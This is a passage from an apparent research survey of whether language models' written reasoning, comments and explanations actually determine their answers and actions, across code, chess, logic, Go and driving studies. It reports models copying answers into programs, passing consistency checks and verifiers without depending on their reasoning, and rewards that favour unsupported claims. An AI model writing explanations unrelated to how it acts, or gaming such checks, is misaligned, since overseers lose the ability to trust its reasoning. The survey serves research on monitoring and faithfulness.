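Lyu and colleagues' guarantee of faithfulness covers only the code. In their main experiments, they did not enforce any link between the code and its comments. They present the comments as a way for people who don't program to understand and debug the system, but those readers are the least able to notice when a comment doesn't match the code.

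Comments can still influence which code the model writes, because the model generates them first. Removing them made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K, date questions and kitchen tasks. But on the family-relations questions, one general instruction to answer the subquestions with a program, written as a comment, raised accuracy by 31.3 points. This shows that including a comment can affect accuracy, but not that the code follows what the comment states.

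Variable names raise a similar problem because Python doesn't check what they mean. A variable called `member_price` can hold the price for non-members. Gao and colleagues dropped the comments for word problems, where they brought no further benefit, but found that meaningful names were critical to accuracy.

### Programs that restate an answer

Newer models often write a long chain of thought before the program, so they may solve the problem themselves before writing code. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning routes between them, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. Although the prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, 85% of the chains of thought contained some solving, which took up 24% of all reasoning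 tokens.

Most of this work was redundant. A model judge found that 77% to 89% of programs following such a chain, depending on the model, computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the chain. Some of these fixed a few decisions in advance or arranged their search to find the answer already chosen. The simplest 47 just printed an answer. In the shop example, that program would be `total = 68`, which runs without error but doesn't show how the total was calculated.

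Copying the answer from the chain of thought matters most when the chain is wrong. None of the 19 programs that printed a wrong answer from the chain was correct, while 32% of the 84 programs that computed their own answer were. When the chain was right, all 26 programs that printed its answer passed, so a test that checks only outputs can't distinguish copying from solving.

Of the 84 programs judged to compute the answer afresh, 37 still reached the same wrong answer as the chain. The judge may have missed some subtle copying, or the model may have misread the question and built the same mistake into both the chain and the program.

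Warnings in the prompt reduced solving by only about a quarter. They nearly eliminated printed answers in the setting where these were most common, but the model still often decided part of the solution in advance. Amonkar and colleagues reduced solving much more by replacing the values in each problem with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This cut the tokens spent on solving by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

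For the shop, this would mean hiding the price and the customer's status until the program runs. The model then couldn't print 68 or assume the customer is a member. It would have to write a rule covering both cases, although the rule could still be wrong. Amonkar and colleagues tried placeholders on only two of their four tasks, where the values separate cleanly from the problem's structure. With placeholders, one of the two models wrote 54% more reasoning per problem, and in the longest examples the extra text was about making the program handle values the model couldn't see.

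### Training a model to follow its own program

*PAL* and *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* prompted models without training them. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph. Each node holds a number or an operation, and links show which results feed into which operations. In the discount example, two nodes would hold 80 and 0.85, and a third would multiply them. Training started with SFT on example graphs and continued with GRPO, which rewarded valid graphs that gave the right result and resembled a reference graph.

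In one set of experiments, the model also had to state an answer after the graph. An extra reward compared the stated answer $y_{\text{ans}}$ with the result of running the graph, $y_{\text{graph}}$:

$$S_f = \begin{cases} 3.0 & \text{if the two values match} \\ -0.5 & \text{if they differ} \\ -1.5 & \text{if the graph cannot run} \\ -2.0 & \text{if the answer or graph is missing} \end{cases}$$

This is a consistency reward, and a model can earn it without using its graph to find the answer. Senatorov and colleagues therefore also tested whether the answer depended on the graph. They edited the graph, gave it back to the model and checked whether its new stated answer matched the edited graph's result. A model passed a question only if its answer matched the graph's result both before and after the edit.

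| Dataset | Passed after SFT | Passed after SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 40.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic questions) | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| GSM8k+ (altered word problems) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reward seems to have done more to make the models' answers agree with their graphs than to make the answers depend on them. On iGSM, the accuracy of stated answers and the accuracy of executed graphs ended up only 0.2 points apart, but the models still failed the editing test more than half the time. Some failures could be arithmetic errors made while following the edited graph.

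GSM8k+ changes what the arithmetic symbols mean. For example, "+" might mean "add, then subtract 2", so that 5 + 6 gives 9. For Qwen3-4B, running the graphs gave the correct answer in 44.29% of cases, but the stated answers were correct in only 0.20%. In 42.0% of cases, the stated answers matched the answers to the original problems. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised those answers.

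Another possible explanation is that the model read its own graph but applied ordinary arithmetic. It would then get the original answer whenever the graph was correct, which is about as often as the stated answers matched. If the editing test also uses the altered operations, it would score such a model at zero, so it can't tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the safe choice is to use the executed result rather than the stated one.

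On MATH, graph-trained models averaged only 19% accuracy, compared with 61% for models trained by GRPO to reason in ordinary text. The researchers partly attribute the gap to memorised solutions in ordinary language, but many of these problems may also be hard to express as a graph of simple operations. On the other four datasets, the graph-trained models had the best average accuracy.

### Turning written steps into logic

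A developer can also check each step of the reasoning against formal rules, instead of asking for a program that produces the answer. *PCRLLM* (2025) has the model state the premises, rule and conclusion of every step, so that a program can check each inference separately. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) uses types, labels that restrict how values can be combined. Its checker rejects a step that adds dollars to a number of items. It also looks for a path of valid steps from the numbers in the question to the answer.

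Perrier sampled GPT-5's reasoning on 199 questions from GSM8K. His looser standard requires valid inputs for only 30% of the steps, so a run can pass with most of its steps unsupported. Under this standard, 586 of 1,200 runs passed. Of the runs that passed, 87.2% had the right answer, compared with 40.9% of those that failed. Passing is useful evidence that an answer is correct, although easier questions may also produce reasoning that is easier to check.

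The headline rise in accuracy, from 19.6% to 69.8%, overstates the effect of the check, because the lower figure is for GPT-5 answering without written reasoning. Across all 1,200 runs, including those that failed the check, 63.5% of answers were correct. Type checking also can't support Perrier's description of a passing chain as a certificate of faithfulness. Multiplying $80 by 0.85 passes the type check whether or not the customer is a member, and whether or not the model reached its answer that way.

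*VeriCoT* comes closer to checking the membership claim. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, use a language model to translate each step $i$ of a chain of thought into a logical formula $F_i$. A solver then compares the formula with the set $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ of statements already accepted:

- If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models F_i$, the step follows from those statements, and the system accepts it.
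- If $\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models \neg F_i$, the step contradicts them.
- Otherwise, the language model looks for a premise $P_i$ in the source text or common sense that would make the step follow. If it can't find one, the step is ungrounded.

A step counts as untranslatable if the model can't express it in the logic. In the discount example, the order or the shop's records would need to support the claim "this customer is a member".

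Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with Charlie, who was born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" follows once the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. They claim that the solver would find a contradiction if the step gave 15 instead of 18. But someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so under their formulas the step is ungrounded rather than contradictory. The system should still reject the step, but a small difference between the intended meaning and the formula changes the diagnosis.

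Another risk is that a language model searching for premises to support a step may invent them. Feng and colleagues use a second model to judge the premises. For tax-law questions, it accepted 93.5% of premises drawn from the text and 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. They acknowledge that the solver can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but can't guarantee that the original text or the premises are correct.

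They applied the check to chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then showed the model the errors and asked it to revise the chains that had failed:

| Dataset | Chains passing, before → after revision | Correct answers among passing chains | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
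| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

These pass rates are for whole chains, and a chain fails if it has one bad step. If each chain had five steps that passed independently, a pass rate of 15.2% would mean that about 69% of steps passed, and 45.2% would mean about 85%. Ungrounded steps were the most common cause of failure. Ungrounded steps and contradictions became less common after revision, but translation failures barely changed.

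So the feedback reduced the number of steps that the check marks as unsupported, but the answers hardly improved, and on ProofWriter they got slightly worse. The model saw the missing premises and the solver's results while rewriting, so it may have learned how to word a chain that passes the check without changing how it reached its answer. *VeriCoT* doesn't test whether the answer depends on the chain.

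Feng and colleagues also used the check to select training data for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. SFT on chains that had passed raised its accuracy on ProofWriter to 51.1%, compared with 47.3% for SFT on randomly chosen chains. The model trained on passing chains was no more likely to produce chains that passed, with a pass rate of 23.2% compared with 24.6% for the model trained on random chains. Both rates were only slightly above the original model's 21.8%. Adding preference training, which used pairs of passing and failing chains to make the passing ones more likely, raised the pass rate most, to 27.8% on ProofWriter and 26.8% on BioASQ. More than 70% of chains still contained at least one step that the system could not translate or support.

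## Claims inside an explanation, checked by an external program

*VeriCoT* has to translate ordinary prose into logic before it can check a step, and this translation fails for some steps. A model can avoid the translation by stating its main claims in a fixed form that a program can read. For instance, after explaining some code, it could add the tag "time: O(n²)", which means the running time grows with the square of the input's length. A program can then compare the tag with the right answer.

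But people read the prose, so a correct tag helps them only if the prose agrees with it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to make the two agree through training. In their code experiment, the model wrote correct tags next to explanations of the wrong program.

### Coupling a rationale to a verifier

Each training example contains a context $x$, a rationale $r$ and a claim $c$, in that order, separated by special markers. A verifier supplies the correct label $y = V(x)$ for the context. For example, if the context is selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list and moves it into position, the label for running time is O(n²).

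Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{claim}} L_{\mathrm{claim}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{cons}} L_{\mathrm{cons}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next word. $L_{\mathrm{claim}}$ penalises errors in the claim, in the settings that use it. The new part is the consistency loss $L_{\mathrm{cons}}$, which applies to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each position in the text. The method averages the hidden states $h_i$ over the positions $S$ of the rationale and passes the average to a linear classifier $g$, the consistency head:

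$$z = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} h_i, \qquad \hat y = g(z)$$

The loss is high when the head assigns high probability to a label other than $y$. Training adjusts the head and the model together, so the model learns to store the verifier's label in the hidden states of its rationale. Despite its name, the consistency loss does not compare the words of the rationale with the claim.

The model could still take the claim straight from the context and ignore the explanation. An optional attention mask prevents this. Attention lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. With the mask, positions in the explanation can draw on the context, but positions in the claim can draw only on the explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan designed the mask for the game of Go, where the context is a board.

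The mask makes information pass through the explanation's positions, but the words there can still be irrelevant. The hidden states at those positions already contain information from the board, so they could carry the right label even if the sentence was "this is an interesting position". Results from the code setting suggest that something like this happens. With a similar mask, the head still recovered every label, but when it received only the model's next-word probabilities at each position of the explanation, its accuracy fell to 69.7% on three properties of the program and 55.0% on twelve.

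In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used a related mask in reinforcement learning that stops the answer from attending to the prompt while the training update is computed. They report that their set of interventions made shortcuts more visible in the chain of thought. This mask, too, blocks only the direct route from the prompt to the answer, so the hidden states of the reasoning can still carry information that the text omits.

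### Testing more than whether the label is there

Ananthula and Kumarappan ran increasingly demanding tests on their models. They first measured how often the head recovers the verifier's label from the rationale. High accuracy shows that the label is decodable, but the model may not use it.

They then swapped spans of text between examples. If the rationale for selection sort is replaced with one for a faster algorithm, a head that relies on the rationale should predict the faster algorithm's complexity.

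Activation patching tests whether a model's hidden states affect what it writes. The experimenter runs the model on one example and saves the hidden states from its rationale, then inserts them while the model processes a different example. If the model then writes the first example's claim, the inserted states influenced what it wrote.

Finally, they read the generated explanations and compared them with the input. Only this test can show whether the prose is true.

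The main results come from five settings:

| Setting | Measure | With consistency loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic states | claim follows patched hidden states | 73–89% | 31% |
| Lean proofs | head predicts whether the proof is valid | 100% | 51.0% |
| Go positions | head predicts the band of win probability | 81.1% | 25.1% |
| Code | head predicts 12 properties of a program | 98.6% | 28.6% |
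| FEVER (fact-checking) | head follows swapped evidence | 42.2% | 35.6% |

The comparisons of head accuracy probably exaggerate the effect of the consistency loss. In the Go setting, the head was untrained in the models without this loss, and an untrained classifier will do badly even if the label is easy to decode. One of these models scored 1.6% with ten bands to choose from, well below random guessing. Training a new probe on each baseline's hidden states would be a fairer control, but the paper doesn't describe one. Training the head on shuffled labels gave 16.0%, which shows that the head needs correct labels, but not that the consistency loss put the information in the hidden states.

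#### Synthetic states

The patching result in the synthetic setting is stronger evidence, because it measures what the model writes. These models had only two layers and learned to name one of eight hidden conditions. All the main versions, including the one without the consistency loss, eventually wrote the right claim every time, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them. Patching after the first layer changed the claim far more often in the models with the loss. Patching after the last layer never changed it, because no later layer could pass the change on to the claim. In this small setting, the loss made the claim depend more on the rationale's hidden states.

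#### Lean proofs

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 examples built from six theorem templates. Each example had a proof, a short rationale and a claim about whether Lean accepts the proof.

To create conflicts, they paired valid proofs with rationales that described an error, and invalid proofs with rationales that approved them. A head trained on the rationale followed the rationale in all 200 cases, while one trained on the proof followed the proof. They present this as the key result because it shows that the head uses whichever span it was trained on.

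Less reassuringly, a head trained on the whole sequence followed the rationale 99.5% of the time. When the rationale wrongly criticised a valid proof, the head nearly always judged the proof invalid. The rationales came from separate lists of stock phrases for valid and invalid proofs, so the wording alone revealed the label.

The written claims were also much less accurate than the head's predictions. In the model whose head reached 100% accuracy on the rationale, the claims were right only 64.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% without the consistency loss. So a model can write the wrong claim directly after a rationale from which the head predicts the right label.

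#### Go positions and fact-checking

For Go, the engine KataGo estimated the win probability in 3,748 positions, and the head had to predict which band, about ten percentage points wide, each estimate fell into. When the commentaries were swapped, the head's predictions followed the new commentary 52% to 55% of the time and the original position about 14% of the time.

It isn't clear how much this result reflects an understanding of Go. According to one appendix, templates generated the commentary for this experiment partly from KataGo's win probability. According to another, the commentary is authentic expert analysis. If the templates did use the win probability, the head was recovering a number that had been used to produce the text.

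FEVER is a dataset of factual claims with evidence that supports them, refutes them or is insufficient. A model trained from scratch reached 44.0% accuracy when its head received only the evidence and 99.0% when its head received the whole sequence. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute the increase to shortcuts in the wording of the claim.

That explanation doesn't fit another of their results. When they kept the claim's wording fixed and changed only the evidence, the whole-sequence head's prediction still matched the new label 98.2% of the time. The head may have used the label itself, which comes at the end of each sequence.

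### Right claims, wrong explanation

In the code setting, the head predicted twelve properties of a program, including its running time, memory use and type of algorithm. Its average accuracy, which the paper calls the coupling, was 98.6%. The consistency loss improved accuracy most on detailed properties. The head identified the type of algorithm in 99.0% of cases with the loss and 13.4% without it.

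When the input was selection sort, the model accurately tagged the code as correct, with O(n²) running time and O(1) memory use. But its explanation began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass," and gave the running time as O(n). A supervisor who read only the explanation would be wrong about what the code does and how long it takes.

Other explanations failed in the same way. The model described a Caesar cipher as a longest-palindrome search, and a primality test as a binary search. Its explanations stated the right time complexity about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options.

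The model learned to write correct tags from ordinary next-word training, so they can't be credited to the consistency loss either. In a rerun with twelve properties and GPT-2's standard tokenizer, 98.3% of the tags were correct both with and without that loss.

#### Why a larger weight changes nothing

Ananthula and Kumarappan raised $\lambda_{\mathrm{cons}}$ from 1 to 10,000 to test whether the consistency loss had been too weak to affect the prose. Coupling stayed at 100%, and the accuracy of the prose stayed between 20% and 30% with no upward trend.

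As in SFT, the model imitates the explanation in the training example instead of writing its own. $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ falls when the model gives those words a higher probability. $L_{\mathrm{cons}}$ falls when the head predicts the right label from the hidden states, regardless of the words. Suppose the training text for selection sort describes summing a list. The model can predict that text perfectly and still store O(n²) in its hidden states, which brings both losses close to zero. $L_{\mathrm{cons}}$ has no term that makes a true sentence more likely than a false one, so it has no gradient path to the emitted words, even with a larger weight.

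A simpler reason also helps explain why the results were so flat. The consistency loss fell almost to zero during the first pass through the data, leaving a gradient so small that multiplying it by 10,000 had little effect. Because the two losses share the model's layers, the consistency loss could still affect the prose indirectly on a harder task, where it takes longer to reach zero, but any such effect would be accidental.

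A probe can influence the text if it helps decide which outputs to reinforce. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a fixed probe to filter a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. This reduced how much reasoning the model wrote after settling on an answer, in both short and long responses.

#### The training text was already false

The biggest weakness of the code experiment is its training data. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so when it describes selection sort as summing a list, it is doing what it was trained to do. This probably also explains why the stated complexity was right less often than chance, since an explanation taken from a different program will often give a different complexity.

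They acknowledge that the prose is unfaithful partly by design, but argue that their main finding still holds because the consistency loss couldn't make the prose more truthful. That seems right, but it is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. The experiment shows that the loss doesn't correct false training text, but not how often a model trained on true explanations would write false ones. They could have tested this, since the dataset also contained true explanations.

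The models in the five main experiments were also no larger than GPT-2. Ananthula and Kumarappan found the same gap in a pretrained GPT-2 and one trained from scratch, and concluded that limited capacity isn't the cause. But both versions had 124 million parameters, so the comparison tests the effect of pretraining, not size. An appendix describes a 20-billion-parameter model that learned to predict properties of Go positions with 56.2% accuracy after five passes through the data, but it gives no results on whether that model's explanations were true.

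### Rewarding the claims a model writes

Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it wrote itself, so a verifier's judgment of a claim can change what the model writes. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend this as the next step, but they did not train a model. They built a grader for Go answers and used it to score 1,373 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. In one sample, the model's commentary got the colours and positions of the stones wrong, even though the board held only four.

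Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did train models this way, using chess. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 10,000 explanations written to a fixed template. Each explanation lists candidate moves and makes claims about them, such as whether a move captures a piece, how the game might continue and how likely the move is to lead to a win. A program can extract these claims by their position in the template and check them against the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

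They then used GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\mathrm{form}} + R_{\mathrm{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{7} w_k r_k$$

$R_{\mathrm{form}}$ measures the format and $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ measures the quality of the chosen move. Each $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim or check. A stated win rate scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and 0 if it is more than 10 points away, and the score falls linearly in between. If the model states 87% and the engine gives 82%, the score is about 0.5. One of the seven scores is a consistency reward for choosing the move with the highest stated win rate.

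The weights $w_k$ change during training to favour the claims on which the model does worst. The model soon learned to recognise when a move gives check, so the weight for that claim fell to its minimum of 0.05. Predicting how the game would continue remained difficult, and its weight rose to 0.24.

For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, the results were:

| Measure | SFT only | SFT, then reward for the move | SFT, then reward for move and claims |
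|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in stated win rate | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Captures described correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Chosen move has the highest stated win rate | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled the share of best moves but made most of the claims worse. Rewarding the claims as well reversed this without reducing move accuracy. The claims are still far from reliable, since the average error in the win rate is more than twice the error at which the reward falls to zero.

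Some of the damage came from missing claims, because the evaluation counts a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B on the move alone gave an average error of exactly 100 points, as would happen if the model had stopped stating win rates altogether.

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't always make reasoning worse. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on logic problems with a reward only for the final answer, then used a theorem prover to check about 89,000 statements from its correct solutions. The problems' premises supported 94.6% of the statements. The results probably differ because a long logical deduction depends on correct intermediate steps, while a chess model can learn to pick good moves without ever stating an accurate win rate. The check also left out solutions with wrong answers, which may contain more bad steps.

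#### Whether the prose improved

The chess experiment can't fully show whether rewarding claims improves the prose around them, because the template leaves little other prose. But Kim and colleagues asked three language models to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. At the same accuracy in choosing moves, Qwen3-8B's explanations scored 3.42 overall with rewards for claims and 2.58 with a reward for the move alone.

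But the lower-scoring model had never learned the template, so the gain may come from the template rather than the rewards. The rating instructions also favoured explanations with win rates and specific moves, and for two of the four criteria they told the judges to ignore whether the numbers were accurate. Relevance, which includes whether the analysis fits the position on the board, improved the least, from 2.50 to 2.86.

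Rewarding the prose directly worked less well. A model trained with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of its explanations as the reward scored 2.25 overall with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 3.42 for the model with verified claims. Kim and colleagues noticed that the lower-scoring model's explanations often sounded like someone thinking aloud, and they suspect the judge wrongly rated this style as careful reasoning.

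The reward for claims seems to have made the model rely more on its text. When the researchers altered the order of the stated win rates, the final move changed in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model rewarded only for its move. This is good evidence of dependence, although they counted any change of move, including changes to a move that the edited text didn't favour.

Their experiment with grade-school maths gives a hint that rewards can help with claims they don't score. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with different combinations of rewards:

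| Training | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| SFT, then reward for the answer | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| SFT, then arithmetic as the only process reward | 75.3% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| SFT, then matching as the only process reward | 75.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| SFT, then both process rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

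Rewarding only the match between the answer and the reasoning also raised the share of correct arithmetic steps to 86.3%, although no reward scored the arithmetic. A model whose answer has to match its reasoning can get the right answer only if the reasoning reaches it, so correct steps become more useful. Ordinary sentences that lead to the answer might become more accurate for the same reason, but there is little reason to expect this of sentences that don't affect the answer.

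#### Rewarding a claim without its support

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, leave more room for ordinary prose. For each logic problem, their model writes an argument that the statement is true, another that it is false and a third that the information is insufficient. The first two include proofs that Lean checks. Each word in argument $r$ then receives the advantage

$$A = A_{\mathrm{global}} + \lambda A_r$$

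where $A_{\mathrm{global}}$ depends on the final answer and the format. $A_r$ depends on whether that argument reaches the right verdict, whether any proof in it is valid, and whether its reasoning and proof agree with the final answer. A bad argument can therefore lose credit even if the final answer is correct.

However, the prose and the proof within an argument share an advantage, so a valid proof can still reinforce an irrelevant explanation. The reward for agreement may reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues report average gains of 1.83% to 6.39% over the strongest competing methods on reasoning benchmarks, but these gains don't measure whether the prose became more accurate. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) assigns credit more finely by rewarding each command in a Lean proof, but only for the formal steps.

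A reward can also teach a model to make claims it can't support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models that must decide whether a statement follows from a set of rules. A valid proof earns 1, a valid refutation earns $r$, and an invalid refutation earns nothing. A model that says the statement follows but gives no valid proof still earns $b$.

Suppose $r = 1$, $b = 0.4$, and the model can write a valid refutation 30% of the time. If the statement doesn't follow, an honest attempt to refute it earns 0.3 on average, while a false claim that it does follow earns 0.4. Reinforcement learning would then favour the false claim. Since a program can check both proofs and refutations in this task, setting $b$ to zero would remove the incentive.

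## Training on annotated reasons, and whether actions come to depend on them

A chess engine can score a claim about a chess move, but no program can score most of the reasons a driving model or a robot might give for its actions. Developers of these systems usually collect examples in which a written reason comes before each action, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to imitate both. The trained model gives sensible reasons and takes sensible actions, but imitation alone may not make its actions depend on its reasons.

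### Why a model can ignore its own reason

Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and the input lists its recent speeds as 8, 6 and 4 metres per second. In the recorded example, the human driver keeps slowing to a stop, and the annotated reason is that the light is red. A model can learn to write "the light is red" from the annotations while predicting the stop only from the falling speeds, in which case its braking doesn't depend on the reason it gives.

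SFT penalises the model's prediction of the action by $-\log P(a \mid x, z)$. Let $X$, $Z$ and $A$ stand for the input, rationale and action across the training data. The lowest average penalty that any model can reach is the entropy $H(A \mid X, Z)$, the uncertainty about the action that remains once the input and the rationale are known. A model that ignores the rationale can get down to $H(A \mid X)$. Reading the rationale can therefore save at most

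$$I(A; Z \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, Z)$$

If stopping and driving on are equally likely given the input, and the reason determines which happens, reading the reason lowers the expected loss on the action by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the speeds in the input already make stopping 99% likely, reading the reason lowers the loss by at most 0.056 nats. If the input determines the action, reading the reason doesn't lower the loss at all.

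This doesn't prove that the model will ignore the reason. Since using the reason neither helps nor hurts prediction, training may leave the model relying on the input, the reason or both. The entropies also don't account for limits on computing power. A long sum determines its own answer, but a model may still need the written steps to find it. So the shortcut should appear mainly where actions are easy to predict from the input, as driving actions over the next few seconds often are.

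### Driving with and without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this with DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from real driving logs, covering 61 kinds of scenario. Each sample has images from the car's cameras and text giving the car's current state, its recent movement and where it is meant to go. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons using the images, labelled facts about the scene (such as the state of the traffic lights) and the path the human driver went on to take. Each reason describes the scene, analyses what matters in it and ends with a broad decision. Human experts reviewed about 5,000 samples and had two regenerated.

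Song and colleagues then fine-tuned several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that takes images and text, leaving out different parts of the data each time. They tested each version on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the plan steers a simulated car while other road users keep to their recorded paths. Higher scores are better, and these are the results for plans three seconds ahead:

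| What the model trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text data and reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and text data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Text data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasons, text data without recent movement | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasons, text data without movement or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
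| Images and reasons only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasons made almost no difference. A model with neither reasons nor images, which therefore couldn't see traffic lights or other cars, scored just as well. The model with reasons had fewer collisions than the one without, but only by about 11 scenarios out of 2,800, which could easily be chance. The results were similar for a second model, LLaVA-1.6.

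Removing the text data lowered the scores sharply. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that planning relies on shortcuts, but even a planner that reasoned perfectly would need to know the car's speed, which one set of camera images doesn't show. The drop shows that the text data matter, but not whether the reasons do. A more informative comparison, missing from the main results, would be a model trained on images alone, without reasons or text data. If it scored well below 54.56, that would mean the reasons help even without the shortcut.

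To test directly whether the plan depended on the reason, Song and colleagues interrupted the fully trained model as it ran, replaced the decision at the end of its reason with an incompatible one from another scenario, and let it continue to the plan. The open-loop score went from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the plans had followed the new decisions, the scores should have dropped much further. The edit left the description and analysis in place, so the model may still have used those. Swapping in contradictory images changed the scores just as little, to 92.36 and 92.27.

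GPT-4.1 had access to the driver's future path when it wrote the reasons, so they could contain information about the plan that the model's other inputs lacked. This should have trained the model to use them. But given the car's speed, recent movement and destination, the reasons probably added little information about a three-second plan.

#### Adding reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues also applied GRPO with 1,000 further samples. For the model that had already trained on reasons, this slightly lowered both scores, to 92.25 and 91.74. Starting from the untuned model, GRPO raised the closed-loop score from 36.99 to 84.51 with the text data, but only to 55.44 without them. Without the text data, the open-loop score fell from 31.50 to 27.84 and collisions rose from 9.87% to 20.41%. The paper describes this result as falling well below the untuned model, although the closed-loop score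 rose.

The paper calls this a stress test of whether reinforcement learning can connect the reason to the plan. The test was weak because the three rewards scored the planned position, the planned speed and the output's format, so a model could earn all of them with an irrelevant reason in the right layout. The runs do show that rewarding good plans doesn't by itself make plans depend on reasons.

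#### Attention and altered inputs

To see where the plan's information came from, Song and colleagues measured attention in the model trained with SFT and then GRPO. These are the shares that went to each source while the model was writing its plan:

| Source | Shallow layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text data | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| The model's own reason | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |
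| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |

Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". The edited decisions support this, although the researchers tested those on the version without GRPO. The attention figures alone might well suggest that the plan depended on the reason, which received more attention than the text data in two of the three layers and about a fifth of the total in the last.

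Attention is weaker evidence than an intervention because it shows which positions a model draws on but not whether they affect the output. Later layers can discard whatever a position contributes. As with the attention mask in the Go experiment, the model could also use the hidden states of the reason to get the car's speed for the plan and ignore the words. A passage's share of attention also depends on its length, since a long reason can receive a lot in total even if each word receives little. Low attention to the reason doesn't prove that the plan is independent of it, because a single word such as "left" can determine the plan. Changing the text and running the model again avoids these problems, provided that a model using the text would have to respond to the edit.

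Song and colleagues' own probe is an intervention, but on the text data. They add a small sideways velocity, a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed $v$, and measure how far the end of the plan moves, from $\mathbf{p}$ to $\tilde{\mathbf{p}}$. Over a plan lasting $T$ seconds, the relative effect is the average of

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{p} - \tilde{\mathbf{p}} \rVert}{\delta\, v\, T}$$

A value of 1 means the plan moved as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. For a car at 10 metres per second with $\delta = 0.1$, that is 3 metres over three seconds. Across 300 scenarios, the value averaged 1.00 at $\delta = 0.02$ and 2.17 at $\delta = 0.1$, which for this car would be about 6.5 metres. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, had a value of 1.35 at $\delta = 0.1$.

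A planner that uses velocity properly should also react when velocity changes, so the value of 1.00 isn't alarming. Overshooting by a factor of two is harder to defend. We can't learn anything about the reasons from either number, because the probe's calculation doesn't include them.

In a cruder version of the probe, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left its current state unchanged. The plans reversed direction. In every output they inspected from the GRPO-tuned model, the reason still supported the correct direction while the plan went the other way. In normal driving the recent path and the reason agree, so the plan appears to follow the reason, much as the phone agent that always taps row two appears to follow its text.

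### Changing the text a robot acts on

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for a robot arm. It studies DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model writes a short reasoning text before every ten steps of movement. The main tests used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate. All ten take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do.

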